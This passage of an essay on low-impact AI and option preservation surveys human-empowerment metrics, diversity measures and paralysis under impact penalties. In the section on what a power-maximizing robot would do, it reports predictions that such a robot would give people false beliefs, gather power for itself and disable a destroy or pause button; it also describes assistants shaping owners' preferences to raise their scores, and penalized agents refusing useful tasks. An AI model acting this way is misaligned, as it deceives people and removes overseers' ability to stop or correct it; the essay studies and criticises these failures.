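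Armstrong replies more directly in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. He accepts that a low-impact agent needs some knowledge of preferences but argues that rough knowledge is enough. People of all political and moral views can agree that the agent shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't worry about convection currents. This simple advice fits many complete systems of values, so the designer doesn't have to find the correct one.

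In the plot of land example, the assistant can estimate the owner's weights well enough to protect the right options but not to choose between them. Suppose it wrongly estimates her weights as 0.2 for food, 0.3 for wildlife and 0.5 for visitors. Repairing still beats waiting, by 0.82 to 0.78. But if the assistant also had to choose the final use, it would pick the wetland over the museum, by 0.62 to 0.50, even though the museum is better on her real weights, by 0.70 to 0.63.

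So the charge of circularity doesn't defeat this approach, because protecting options sometimes takes less information than using them. But if food and visitors each had a 40 percent chance, waiting would be worth 0.80 and repairing only 0.64, so an assistant that repaired the barn because of a bad estimate would have protected the wrong things. Turner was worried about this joint failure.

Armstrong's vase is also an easier case than his bucket, because nearly everyone is against smashing vases. Whether the water in this particular bucket is special depends on what matters to one person, which a robot can't learn from any consensus of moral and political traditions. It could ask her, or it could infer something from how people have already arranged their surroundings, since few of them would leave a precious sample at the edge of a pool.

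### Counting what a person could achieve

The fullest current proposal measures how much people could achieve if they wanted to, instead of guessing what they want. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) would give a machine no task except to increase this power, without pushing the measure to its maximum. Heitzig and Potham (2026) derived most of the formula from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They avoid relying on people's actual goals because those goals change and because no machine or person can reliably infer them from behaviour.

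A goal, in their sense, is a set of states, and a person attains it when the world enters one of them. "Grow a cereal" would be a goal that covers wheat, barley and oats. For each goal g, the robot calculates the person's capability C. It is 1 if she has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is a discount factor times the average capability at the next step, which makes it the probability that she will attain the goal, reduced for delay. The robot needs a model of how she would act if she had that goal, including her mistakes, and of how everyone else would act. One person's power is then

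I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

Someone who can bring about any one of k goals for certain, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power, the same as with empowerment. The exponent ζ, which has to be greater than 1, gives more weight to goals that can be reached reliably. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, gives 4 × (½)² = 1, and log₂ 1 is 0 bits, even though more outcomes are possible.

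Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. If a person fully controls which of k outcomes happens, she has log₂ k bits. If the outcome is fixed whatever she does, she has 0. If pure chance decides, with probability 1/k for each outcome, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2.

The equal weights come from an axiom called *neutrality*, under which power depends on how many goals a person can attain and how well, not on which goals they are. Other axioms produce the sum, the exponent and the logarithm. The axioms therefore assume equal treatment from the start, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms for counting do.

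In the plot of land example, if we read the owner's ratings as her chances of attaining the three goals and set ζ to 2, waiting leaves her 1.12 bits, repairing 1.01 and ploughing −0.14. Waiting scores highest, and what she said about visitors has no effect. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could instead form beliefs about a person's goals and replace the plain sum with an average weighted by those beliefs. With the owner's weights, the averages are 0.90 for repairing, 0.53 for waiting and 0.11 for ploughing, so repairing scores highest again. By adjusting how fast the robot learns about goals, designers could choose any point between an agent that only empowers people and an ordinary assistant.

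Without such beliefs, the result depends on the list of possible goals. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham admit that the list can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to choose which goals to include. But this has the same weakness as relative reachability, where nine settings of a dial counted nine times. In their 2025 paper, they had advised against goals consisting of single states, partly because such goals cause problems when someone describes the world in more detail.

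### Sharing power among people and over time

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξIₕ)

where Iₕ is the power of person h and ξ sets how strongly the formula opposes inequality. With ξ at 1, someone who has no choice at all adds 1 to the sum, someone with a single yes-or-no choice adds ½, and someone with two bits adds ¼. A larger sum means lower aggregate power. Two people with 2 bits each have a P of 1, but if one has 1 bit and the other 3, P falls to about 0.68.

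The formula protects a person's last choice especially strongly. Taking away someone's only yes-or-no choice raises her part of the sum from ½ to 1. Another person with only one such choice adds just ½, so no gift of options to that person could make up for the loss. When ξ is 2, even unlimited gifts to three such people couldn't make up for it. The formula allows more trade-offs when people have many options. The robot may take one of many options from one person if it gives at least two to somebody equally well off, or at least five to somebody with twice as many.

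Oddly, though, every additional person lowers P, because each one adds to the sum. Two people with one bit each have a P of 0, and a third person with one bit lowers it to −0.58. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings, but this one already appears with three people.

The robot then combines P over all future times u, starting from the present time t, and averages over the ways the future might go:

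L = −log₂ E[(Σᵤ γᵣ^(u−t) · 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ]

L is the long-term power that the robot tries to increase. The parameters have the following effects:

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value | Value in the 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| γₕ, the discount factor in C | more weight on goals that take a long time | 0.99 |
| ζ | more weight on goals a person can attain reliably | 2 |
| ξ | more protection for the least powerful | 1 |
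| η | steadier power over time | 1.1 |
| γᵣ | more weight on power in the far future | 0.99 |
| ρ | more effort to reduce uncertainty | 1 (implicitly) |
| βᵣ | stronger preference for the highest-scoring action | 5 |

Suppose two people each get 1 bit in one period and 2 bits in another. With η above 1, the robot favors having them take turns at 2 bits over giving both 1 bit now and 2 bits later, because taking turns keeps the total steady. Heitzig and Potham deliberately keep the last parameter, βᵣ, finite, so the robot picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best one. They think their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximized it without limit might sacrifice those aspects.

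### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid, with one simulated human stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows the learning method can work, but it is an easy test of the weights. Every open cell counted as a possible goal, so opening the door was bound to score well, and nobody on the other side wanted it locked.

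The remaining claims about behaviour are predictions from theory. One of the more attractive is that the robot wouldn't overwhelm people with options, whereas a robot that maximized empowerment would. Suppose a person is R times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular option. With ζ at 2, the robot would offer her about R − 1 options, or about nine if R is 10.

The robot would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order a tenth of the time, obeying at once gives her a capability of 0.891 for the goal she had in mind. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.964, but asking twice lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay. The 2025 paper said that the robot would ask twice, but according to the proof in the 2026 paper, it would ask once. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow helpful social norms, keep its commitments and usually divide resources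 equally.

Other predictions are less comforting. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if the truth would lead them to coordinate badly, and it might gain more power for itself than it gives to anyone else. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. Whether it leaves a pause button working depends on how useful the robot believes itself to be. In one calculation by Heitzig and Potham, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. Unless she is very unlikely to destroy the robot, it disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven.

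Counting people's options instead of the robot's own removes one reason for Turner's factory robot to hide from its designers but adds another, which gets stronger the more helpful the robot estimates itself to be. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power as the robot measures it. This is a weak defence, because people mostly press a pause button when they suspect that the robot has measured something wrongly. Heitzig and Potham do call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

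### Preferences that the agent shapes

An assistant that takes its weights from the owner can also influence what she wants. If its score depends on how well it can satisfy her tastes at the time, it can raise the score for repairing the barn from 0.91 to 1 by persuading her to care only about visitors. Even after a bad decision such as ploughing the land, which is worth 0.22 by her original tastes, it could score 0.9 by persuading her to care only about food.

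*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how such influence might build up in people who use AI assistants. One conversation may do no noticeable harm, but someone who repeatedly acts on distorted beliefs, or on values that aren't really her own, ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, possibly without realizing it. The study compares this to people who "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades. Transcripts don't usually show people's authentic values, so the study mainly measured the potential for this harm rather than the harm itself. An assistant that learns weights from conversation has the same problem, since it can't easily separate what its owner thinks from what it has talked her into.

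A designer could fix the weights according to the preferences the owner states today. The assistant would then gain nothing by persuading her to change them, but it would also ignore the change if she spent a spring watching herons and came to love the marsh. Letting the weights change only for reasons unconnected with the assistant seems better, but this would exclude changes of mind caused by accurate information from the assistant. Neither rule gives the designer a starting point for a child, whose preferences have yet to form.

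An advantage of Heitzig and Potham's plain sum is that their robot never uses anyone's actual goals, so it has no direct reason to change them. The middle ground they suggest would give it a reason, at least if beliefs about a person's current goals determined the weights. The robot could then raise its score by making people want whatever is easiest to attain.

### When people's options conflict

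An assistant that serves one principal may also affect other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The manager gains flexibility and the rest of the team loses it, even though the assistant intends no harm.

They measure the loss by the bystander's empowerment, defined here as the information that her actual actions carry about the state of the world some steps later. They add this up over an episode, discounting later steps, once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, that assistant has disempowered her. Reachability can miss this loss. For example, if an assistant opens and shuts a door on its own schedule, the bystander may still end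 up on either side, but her actions no longer determine which.

Yang and colleagues also prove when such a loss must occur. An action is a trade-off if it increases the user's empowerment and reduces the bystander's by at least δ. If the trained assistant's extra use of trade-offs adds up to m, and the bystander gains at most ε elsewhere, she loses overall whenever mδ is greater than ε. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and the experiments are more informative about how often the loss occurs. In simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes, disempowerment occurred in 27 to 96 percent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The rate changed a great deal with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants weren't always worse. Designers can therefore reduce the problem by changing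 what they reward, though the simulated people followed fixed rules and couldn't adapt to an assistant that kept getting in their way.

One possible standard is neutrality between people's aims. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* proposes that giving several objectives access to the same optimization process shouldn't change their shares of resources. This would stop a machine from systematically favouring some people's aims, but it takes the starting shares as given, so a team that starts with no meeting rooms would still have none.

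Finally, suppose the owner inherited the plot with a brother who cares only about food. Ploughing is worth 0.22 to her and 0.9 to him, repairing 0.91 to her and 0.1 to him, and waiting 0.71 to her and 0.9 to him. If the two count equally, waiting has the highest total, and it also gives the worse-off sibling the most. Repairing would have the highest total only if her wishes counted more than four times as much as his. But her figure for waiting assumes that she will choose how the plot is used next year, and his assumes that he will. If they grow wheat, he gets 0.9 and she gets 0.22. Heitzig and Potham's formula partly accounts for this, because it estimates what each person could attain while the others pursue their own goals.

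## Weighting options by how different they are

Estimating what each sibling could attain takes a lot of information. Someone without that information could look only at the options themselves and keep ones that differ from each other, since near-duplicates are poor insurance.

In the standard example, Ann can travel by blue car or red car, while Ben can travel by red car or train. Each has two options, but Ben seems to have more choice. As van Hees reports, Pattanaik and Xu used a case like this against their own independence axiom, one of the three that lead to counting options. If having only the train offers as much freedom as having only the blue car, the axiom requires that the two travellers still have equal freedom after both also get the red car. But the red car adds a lot of choice for someone who has only the train and very little for someone who has only the blue car.

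### Groups of similar options

Pattanaik and Xu's own remedy, published in 2000, requires only a list of which pairs of options are similar. We divide the options into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to each other, and the score is the number of groups. Ann's two cars fit into one group, so she scores 1. Ben's car and train need two groups, so he scores 2. Someone with both cars and the train also scores 2.

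Two options can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. For example, a moped may be similar to both a bicycle and a motorbike, while the bicycle and the motorbike are too different to share a group. The three vehicles need two groups, and the moped can go in either. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) uses a case with this structure to show that the two dissimilar options tie with the full set of three, and that both sets rank above a pair of similar options.

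Bossert and colleagues also set out three axioms behind the rule. The first is that all sets with a single option are equally diverse. The second is that adding an option to a group of mutually similar ones increases diversity if the new option is unlike at least one of them, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The third, which is more technical, specifies when the ranking of two sets must stay the same after each is merged with another set. For a finite list of options, only the rule of fewest groups satisfies all three.

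The rule ignores degrees of similarity. In an example from van Hees, a blue train has much more in common with a red bus than with a glass of red wine. But if all three count as dissimilar, the rule ranks a choice between the train and the bus equally with a choice between the train and the wine. If no two options are similar, every option needs its own group, and the rule is the same as counting the options.

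Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, start from a ranking of all pairs of options by how dissimilar they are, then compare two sets by the most dissimilar pair in each. If walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar pair, someone who can do either has more diverse options than someone with a bicycle, a car and the train. But walking and the train also tie with all four modes of transport together, which Bervoets and Gravel admit is counterintuitive. Van Hees makes a similar objection about free speech. If only the most distant pair of opinions matters, a country that permits only the extreme left and the extreme right offers more freedom than one that permits everything except the extreme right.

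### Distances between options

To weigh many small differences against one large one, a measure needs numbers. Weitzman, in *On Diversity*, builds the value of a set from the distance d between every two options in it. If a set with one option has value 0, the value of a larger set S is

V(S) = max over x in S of [V(S without x) + d(x, the nearest remaining option)]

We remove the options one at a time until only one is left. Each time, we write down how far the removed option was from its nearest remaining neighbour, and at the end we add up these distances. The total can depend on the order of removal, and V is the largest possible total.

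Suppose the two cars are 1 apart and each is 10 from the train. Ann's options are then worth 1 and Ben's are worth 10. All three together are worth 11, because removing the blue car takes away 1 and then removing the red car takes away 10.

Every order gives 11 here, but the order can affect the total. Suppose the bicycle, moped and motorbike are in a row, each 1 from the next, so the bicycle and motorbike are 2 apart. Removing the moped first gives 1 + 2 = 3, while removing the bicycle first gives 1 + 1 = 2. V is the largest total, 3. Nehring and Puppe explain in *Diversity* that the order never matters if, among any three options, the two greatest distances are equal. Distances on an evolutionary tree can have this property, but ordinary distances usually don't.

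When the property fails, V can behave oddly. The motorbike adds 1 to a set that contains only the moped, but 2 to a set that contains the moped and the bicycle. One would expect a new vehicle to add less diversity when the set already contains more vehicles.

Van Hees shows that this difficulty also arises outside Weitzman's formula. Suppose holidays in Greece can last one, two, three or four weeks, and a holiday's distance from a set is its distance to the nearest member. Suppose also that all sets containing just one holiday tie, that adding the same holiday to two tied sets favours the set it is further from, and that a set already ahead stays ahead if the new holiday is at least as far from it as from the other set.

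The set {1}, which offers only one week, ties with {4}, which offers only four weeks. Three weeks is further from one week than from four, so adding it to both sets makes {1, 3} rank above {3, 4}. Two weeks is equally far from both new sets, so adding it keeps the order, and {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. But if we add two weeks first, {2, 4} ranks above {1, 2}, and adding three weeks then makes {2, 3, 4} rank above {1, 2, 3}. These results contradict each other, so no ranking can meet all these conditions.

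### Attributes that at least one option has

Nehring and Puppe avoid this problem by starting from attributes instead of distances. In Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, the diversity of a set is the total value of all the attributes that at least one of its members has:

v(S) = Σ λ_f, over every attribute f that some option in S has

The weight λ_f is never negative, and each attribute counts only once, however many options have it. Nehring and Puppe's example uses whales, rhinos and sharks; the weights here are invented. Suppose being a mammal is worth 2, and the features peculiar to whales and those peculiar to rhinos are worth 1 each. The features peculiar to sharks, including being the only fish in the example, are worth 3. Each species alone is then worth 3. Whales and sharks together are worth 6, but whales and rhinos together are worth only 4, because "mammal" counts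 once.

Under this formula, an option never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it, because the larger set's extra options can only make some of the added option's attributes redundant.

The formula can also capture differences that distances between pairs miss. Nehring and Puppe show this with strings of zeros and ones, which can represent holidays with four yes-or-no features: by the sea, abroad, in summer and with friends. Ann and Ben can both choose a holiday with none of these features, a summer holiday with friends, or a summer holiday by the sea. Ann can also go abroad in summer, and Ben can also go to the sea with friends in winter. Within each person's set of four holidays, any two differ in exactly two features. A measure based only on distances would therefore have to rank the two sets equally, even though Ann can choose either way on every feature and Ben can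 never go abroad.

For the plot of land, suppose the relevant attributes are "grown", "built" and "wild". The cereals are grown, the museum is built and the wetland is wild. If each attribute has a weight of 1, ploughing scores 1 because the three options it leaves are all grown. Repairing the barn keeps "built" and "wild", and waiting keeps "grown" and "wild", so they tie at 2. If "built" has a weight of 2, repairing scores highest, with 3.

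Repairing and waiting both keep "wild", so the choice between them depends only on whether "built" matters more than "grown". Ploughing can never beat waiting, because waiting also keeps "grown". Ploughing can beat repairing only if "grown" outweighs "built" and "wild" together.

### Where the judgements go

| Measure | What someone has to supply | Judgements for five uses | Plough | Repair | Wait |
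|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest groups | Whether each pair is similar | 10 yes-or-no answers | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weitzman's recursion | A distance for each pair | 10 numbers | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of attributes | A weight for each attribute | Up to 31 numbers | 1 | 2 | 2 |

(The first row treats only the cereals as similar to each other. The second puts the cereals 1 apart and every other pair 10 apart.)

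All three measures rank ploughing last, although it wins a simple count. Unlike the count, they don't reward the owner for listing more kinds of wheat, unless someone decides that the kinds are very different. But small changes to the inputs break the tie between the other two actions. If the owner puts the museum and the wetland 8 apart because both attract visitors, waiting wins by 10 to 8. If she puts wheat and the wetland 8 apart because both are open land, repairing wins by the same margin. Both judgments are reasonable, and which similarity matters depends on what she cares about.

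So measuring diversity still requires judgements of value, which go into the similarities, distances or weights. This is easiest to see with attributes, because the formula is a special case of Kreps's sum over possible tastes. Each attribute acts as a taste that gives λ_f to any option with that attribute and 0 to the rest. An owner who sets the weight of "built" is therefore doing much the same thing as one who sets the weight of an auxiliary goal. Nehring and Puppe mention that their approach can be interpreted in terms of the value of keeping options.

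The number of possible attributes also grows very fast, since any group of options could share one. With 20 options there are 190 pairs but 1,048,575 possible attributes. Nehring and Puppe reduce the number by ruling out whole classes of unnatural attributes, such as weighing an odd number of grams. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which attributes are natural.

Conservationists have had the same argument about biodiversity. Baumgärtner (2007), in *Why the measurement of species diversity requires prior value judgements*, rejects the common view that scientists can measure diversity first and leave questions of value until afterwards. Newman and Peres-Neto, in *From metrics to meaning*, describe a biologist who can protect only one of two sites. One has more species, while the other has fewer species in more even numbers. Ecologists often compare such sites by an effective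 number of species,

(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where pᵢ is the share of species i and a higher q gives more weight to common species. Suppose three species make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of one site, and two species make up half each of the other. The first site has the higher score when q is 0, by 3 to 2. When q is 4, the second site is slightly ahead, by 2 to 1.94. Newman and Peres-Neto argue that the choice of q isn't a scientific decision, because it expresses which aspect of diversity someone wants to prioritize.

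The best reply is that people may find it easier to agree on what is similar than on what is valuable. Bossert and colleagues suggest using objective judgement or social norms to decide how similar options are. For example, one can compare two political parties by their policies on tax, education, the environment and defence. *The nature and measurement of freedom* points out that psychologists have also studied similarity widely. Nehring and Puppe accept that measures based on dissimilarity are useful only if our intuitions about dissimilarity are easier to access than those about diversity.

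Those intuitions are probably easier to identify in many cases. The owner and her brother disagree about what the land is for, but both can see that wheat is more like barley than like a museum, and that is enough to rank ploughing last. People seem to stop agreeing when the comparisons get finer. Bervoets and Gravel expect most biologists to accept that trout and salmon are more alike than chimpanzees and bees, but not that the second pair is exactly twice as far apart as the first, which is the kind of measurement Weitzman's formula requires.

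How similar two options are also depends on their purpose. Wheat and oats are close substitutes for most people, but not for someone with coeliac disease who can eat only the oats. The special water in Armstrong's bucket may look just like tap water, but only the difference between them mattered. People who agree about similarity can therefore rule out an action that keeps only near-duplicates, but their agreement is much less likely to settle a choice between repairing and waiting, where the siblings disagree about what is worth having.

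### A very different but terrible option

Diversity wouldn't be a good guide to the worth of a set of options even if everyone agreed on how similar the options were. Bervoets and Gravel mention the option of being beheaded at dawn. This is very unlike travelling by car, so a choice between a blue car and a beheading is more diverse than a choice between two cars, but nobody would prefer it.

Suppose that ploughing would also let the owner turn the plot into a toxic waste dump next year. Under the rule of fewest groups, ploughing now scores 2 and ties with the other actions. If the dump is 10 from every other use, ploughing scores 12 under Weitzman's formula and gets the highest score. With attributes, ploughing again ties at 2 if "toxic" has a weight of 1. The owner can keep the dump from raising the score by giving "toxic" a weight of 0, but only because she already knows she doesn't want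 a dump.

Having the dump as an extra option does no harm if she is free to refuse it, but an agent does harm if it gives up the museum or the wetland to keep the dump. Bossert and colleagues don't equate diversity with desirability. They suggest that less diversity may be better in a coalition, which can become stronger by adding a member who agrees with everyone else.

Bervoets and Gravel suggest first dropping every option that no reasonable person would pick from the set, then comparing sets by their most dissimilar remaining pair. This excludes the beheading and the dump, but adding a good option can lower a set's score. Suppose Ben can choose between an old car and a slow train, and reasonable people differ over which is better. His set has some diversity. If someone also offers him a fast car with a driver, which every reasonable person would prefer, only that option remains after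 the first step, and Ben's score falls to that of someone with no choice. Bervoets and Gravel acknowledge that their ranking can treat an added option as a loss of freedom, and they think this limits its usefulness.

### Adding diversity to direct benefits

Another approach is to score worth and diversity separately and add them. *What to preserve*, which applies diversity theory to conservation, allows for adding direct benefits to the value of diversity. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains how Weitzman used this idea to decide which species Noah should take aboard when he can't take all of them. The priority of a species is

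R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

Here D is how distinctive the species is, U is its other value (such as a panda's cuteness or a goat's usefulness), ΔP is how much a place on the ark improves its chance of survival, and C is the cost of the place. A distinctive species can therefore lose its place to a useful one or one that costs less to save.

Nehring and Puppe likewise add the value of the surviving species to people's benefit from consumption, and sum the result over time, discounting later years. They multiply the weight of each attribute by the chance that no other surviving species has it. In their example, society can save either one of the few rhino species or an unusual species with many fairly distant relatives. Suppose the attributes that all rhinos share are worth 10, and the unusual species has attributes worth 2 that no other species has. If there is a 5 percent chance that the other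 rhinos have died out, saving this rhino species is worth 0.5 for the shared attributes. If that chance later rises to 80 percent, saving it is worth 8. The unusual species is worth more at first and the rhino species more later, so the choice depends on how much society discounts the future.

This advice is useful for keeping options open, because a near-duplicate is redundant only while the other option remains available. Barley may add little to wheat this year, but it would matter much more if the offer for the wheat were likely to expire.

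Adding the two scores still requires someone to decide how much diversity is worth a given amount of direct benefit. It may also count the value of variety twice. If the owner values variety only because she doesn't know what she will want, Kreps's sum already includes that value, so she has no reason to add a bonus. A separate term for diversity makes more sense if she values variety for its own sake, as many people do with species.

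### Diversity as a goal for machines

The forum post *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* assumes that people may well build a powerful AI system that maximizes something, and proposes the long-run diversity of states in the universe as the least harmful goal. For example, the sequence 0123456789 is more diverse than 1010101010. States count as qualitatively different if they are far apart in a "semantic space", where a cat is closer to a dog than to a chair. The proposal also excludes choices that destroy other agents' meaningful choices, which would presumably rule out a cheap kit for building nuclear weapons at home.

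The post responds to an earlier proposal that AI should empower people. By the author's summary, critics worried that power is hard to define. A machine might immobilize people to increase what they could do later, or stop them from making choices that reduce their power, such as withdrawing to live in the mountains. The author thinks a machine concerned with diversity would leave people more freedom, because it couldn't rule out that such a retreat was good for everyone in the long run.

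A commenter on the post raises three problems with empowerment: people care about others as well as themselves, they care about the near future as well as the distant one, and it isn't clear how to combine the power of many agents. The commenter thinks these problems are manageable and suggests empowering every agent in the world. The post's author replies that this would be essentially the same as their own proposal.

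Neither side of this exchange deals with the terrible option. A universe with a thousand kinds of misery could be more diverse than one where everyone is content in much the same way. Excluding choices that take away other people's options doesn't solve this, and it's hard to apply strictly. If the owner turns the barn into a museum, the gravel yard takes away her brother's wheat, and if she grows wheat, she loses the museum. A machine that excluded every such choice would allow neither, so it would need a way to judge which of these losses matters more.

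## How option preservation can lead to paralysis

A rule that a machine must never take away an option forbids everything it could do with the plot of land. Ploughing removes two of the five possible uses, while repairing the barn and waiting each remove three. Yet the owner can't avoid doing one of these.

*Paralysis* occurs when a rule permits no action, or none except doing nothing. The simplest cause is a ban on losing any option. An agent can also do nothing because its penalty for losing options is too high for the task to be worth doing, or because it foresees many small losses that add up to more than the task is worth.

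### A ban on every loss

Lawyers have argued for decades about a similar rule, the precautionary principle, which is that governments should guard against harms not yet proven. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) does not object to its weak versions. One of these, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. He objects to the strong version, which requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.

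In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. It forbids even regulation because regulation has its own risks. Long trials of a new drug protect patients if the drug is dangerous, but if it works, some patients will die waiting for it. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

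Sunstein's arsenic example shows that even a small risk can be enough to rule out an action. The United States allowed 50 parts per billion of arsenic in drinking water, which in the worst case might have killed more than 100 people a year. A proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. But an expensive regulation can also cause deaths, because people with less money tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, so the new limit might have caused from 4 to nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates, but a government that had to avoid every plausible risk of death could neither keep the old limit nor adopt the new one.

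This paralysis arises only if every course of action carries some risk. Sunstein thinks this is usually true, but if one course had no plausible risk, following the strong principle would mean taking it. Similarly, a ban on losing cells doesn't paralyse an agent in the corridor that has time to spare, because it can move without putting any cell out of reach.

Sunstein also argues that so many people believe the strong principle gives guidance because they notice only some of the risks. People mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. An owner who thinks this way would see that ploughing destroys the wetland, but she might not count the barn that falls down while she waits. The rule would then seem to require waiting.

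### Breaking eggs

Krakovna and colleagues give a domestic example of the same problem. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette. If its designers forbid it to make the starting state unreachable, it can't make the omelette, no matter how high the reward. Yet they don't want to drop the rule, because without it the agent might break a vase by walking through it to save a few steps.

Their solution is to replace the ban with a graded penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 5 points for breaking eggs and 5 for breaking a vase. Making the omelette earns 50 points, so the agent makes it and nets 45. The shortcut through the vase gains only 2 points, so the agent walks around. The penalty can be the same for eggs and vases because the task rewards differ. Any penalty between 2 and 50 points would produce the same behaviour.

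A graded penalty always leaves the agent something to do. If the owner of the plot loses 2 points for each use she forecloses, she loses 4 points by ploughing and 6 by taking either of the other two actions. Suppose ploughing also earns 3 points this year and the others earn nothing. The totals are then −1, −6 and −6. She ploughs because −1 is the highest total, even though all three are negative.

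Sunstein doesn't propose a replacement for the precautionary principle, but he wants regulators to consider all the risks, including those of regulating. He thinks a sensible revision would weigh the risks against each other and pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes. This also replaces a ban with a comparison of losses, and it needs weights for the same reason.

Doing nothing can still score highest. If the penalty for broken eggs were 60 points, the agent would leave the eggs alone and the cook would go hungry. This is a particular danger under attainable utility preservation (AUP) because doing nothing (the no-op) never has a penalty.

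### A penalty heavier than the reward

Turner and colleagues found an exact limit in their 2019 experiments. In most of their small grids, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal cell, which ended the episode. The agent could then collect nothing for any auxiliary goal, so every attainable value fell to zero.

As a result, the penalty for finishing was the agent's entire ability to achieve the auxiliary goals:

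penalty = Σᵢ |0 − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

This is also the scaling term by which the agent divides the penalty. The ratio is therefore exactly 1, and the agent's score for finishing is

R_AUP = 1 − λ · 1 = 1 − λ

At the default λ of 0.67, finishing is worth 0.33. At a λ of 1.5, it is worth −0.5, while standing still is worth 0. So an agent with λ above 1 never finishes, however easy the task is. This limit was the same across different grids and random auxiliary goals because neither affects the ratio.

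The limit is 1 because the reward for reaching the goal is 1. If the designers had set the reward at 10, the limit would have been 10. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying the reward and λ by the same number leaves the agent's best policy unchanged.

The limit also depends on an unusual feature of the setup: finishing the task ended the episode, which left the agent with no further options. A robot that puts a crate on a shelf and then waits for its next job still has options, so its penalty for finishing would be much less than the full λ. The derivation also doesn't apply to the grid with the conveyor belt, which had no goal cell and where the agent earned its point by rescuing the vase.

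Still, the penalty can be larger than λ when an action improves the agent's prospects, because an agent can gain more than its current attainable value but can't lose more than that. If an action triples the total, the change is twice the scaling term, and the penalty is 2λ. At the default setting that is 1.34, more than the reward for the task. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so an agent could refuse a useful job because doing it would make the agent much more capable.

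### Starting strict and relaxing

Turner and colleagues suggest looking for a workable λ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does its job. Starting high is safer because if the machine is useless, the designer can try again, whereas too low a value may lead to a broken machine or an injured worker. In the grid with the crate, they found that the agent began to cause side effects again when λ was too small.

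The factory assistant shows when this procedure works. Cutting across the floor was worth 0.9 and following the wall 0.729. Suppose that, before multiplying by λ, the total penalty is 0.8 for the route that knocks over the machine and 0.2 for the route along the wall. The assistant then behaves as follows:

| λ | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| above about 3.6 | stands still |
| between about 0.29 and 3.6 | follows the wall |
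| below about 0.29 | cuts across and knocks over the machine |

If a designer starts λ at 5 and slowly lowers it, the assistant first moves at about 3.6, when it takes the safe route. The designer can lower λ much further before the assistant takes the other route, so the setting does not need to be precise.

But suppose the penalty doesn't account for the machine, so both routes have a penalty of 0.2. The robot stands still until λ falls to 4.5, then immediately cuts across the floor and causes the accident, even though the designer was as careful as before. Lowering λ slowly protects against giving the penalty too little weight, but not against a penalty that measures the wrong thing.

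In the off-switch grid, the model-free version of AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. Leaving it alone was the right behaviour there, and the agent couldn't reach the goal without disabling it. But the same setting would have stopped the agent from ever reaching a goal cell in the other grids, where reaching it was harmless, so no value of λ would have made this version work in every grid.

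People also have to stop relaxing the setting in time. In an earlier version of the method, which Turner posted in 2018, designers would give the agent a small impact budget and increase it until the agent became useful. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that greedy people would abuse this. Turner agreed, and knew of no reliable way to automatically find the lowest budget that works without building in human values. A company whose robot has just become slightly useful has an obvious reason to increase the budget again.

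### Many small losses

Losing options can stop an agent from acting even when each loss is small. If a job takes 200 steps and the agent loses 0.01 points at each one, it loses 2 points in total, so it won't do the job for a reward of 1. The more consequences the agent can foresee, the more of these small losses it will find.

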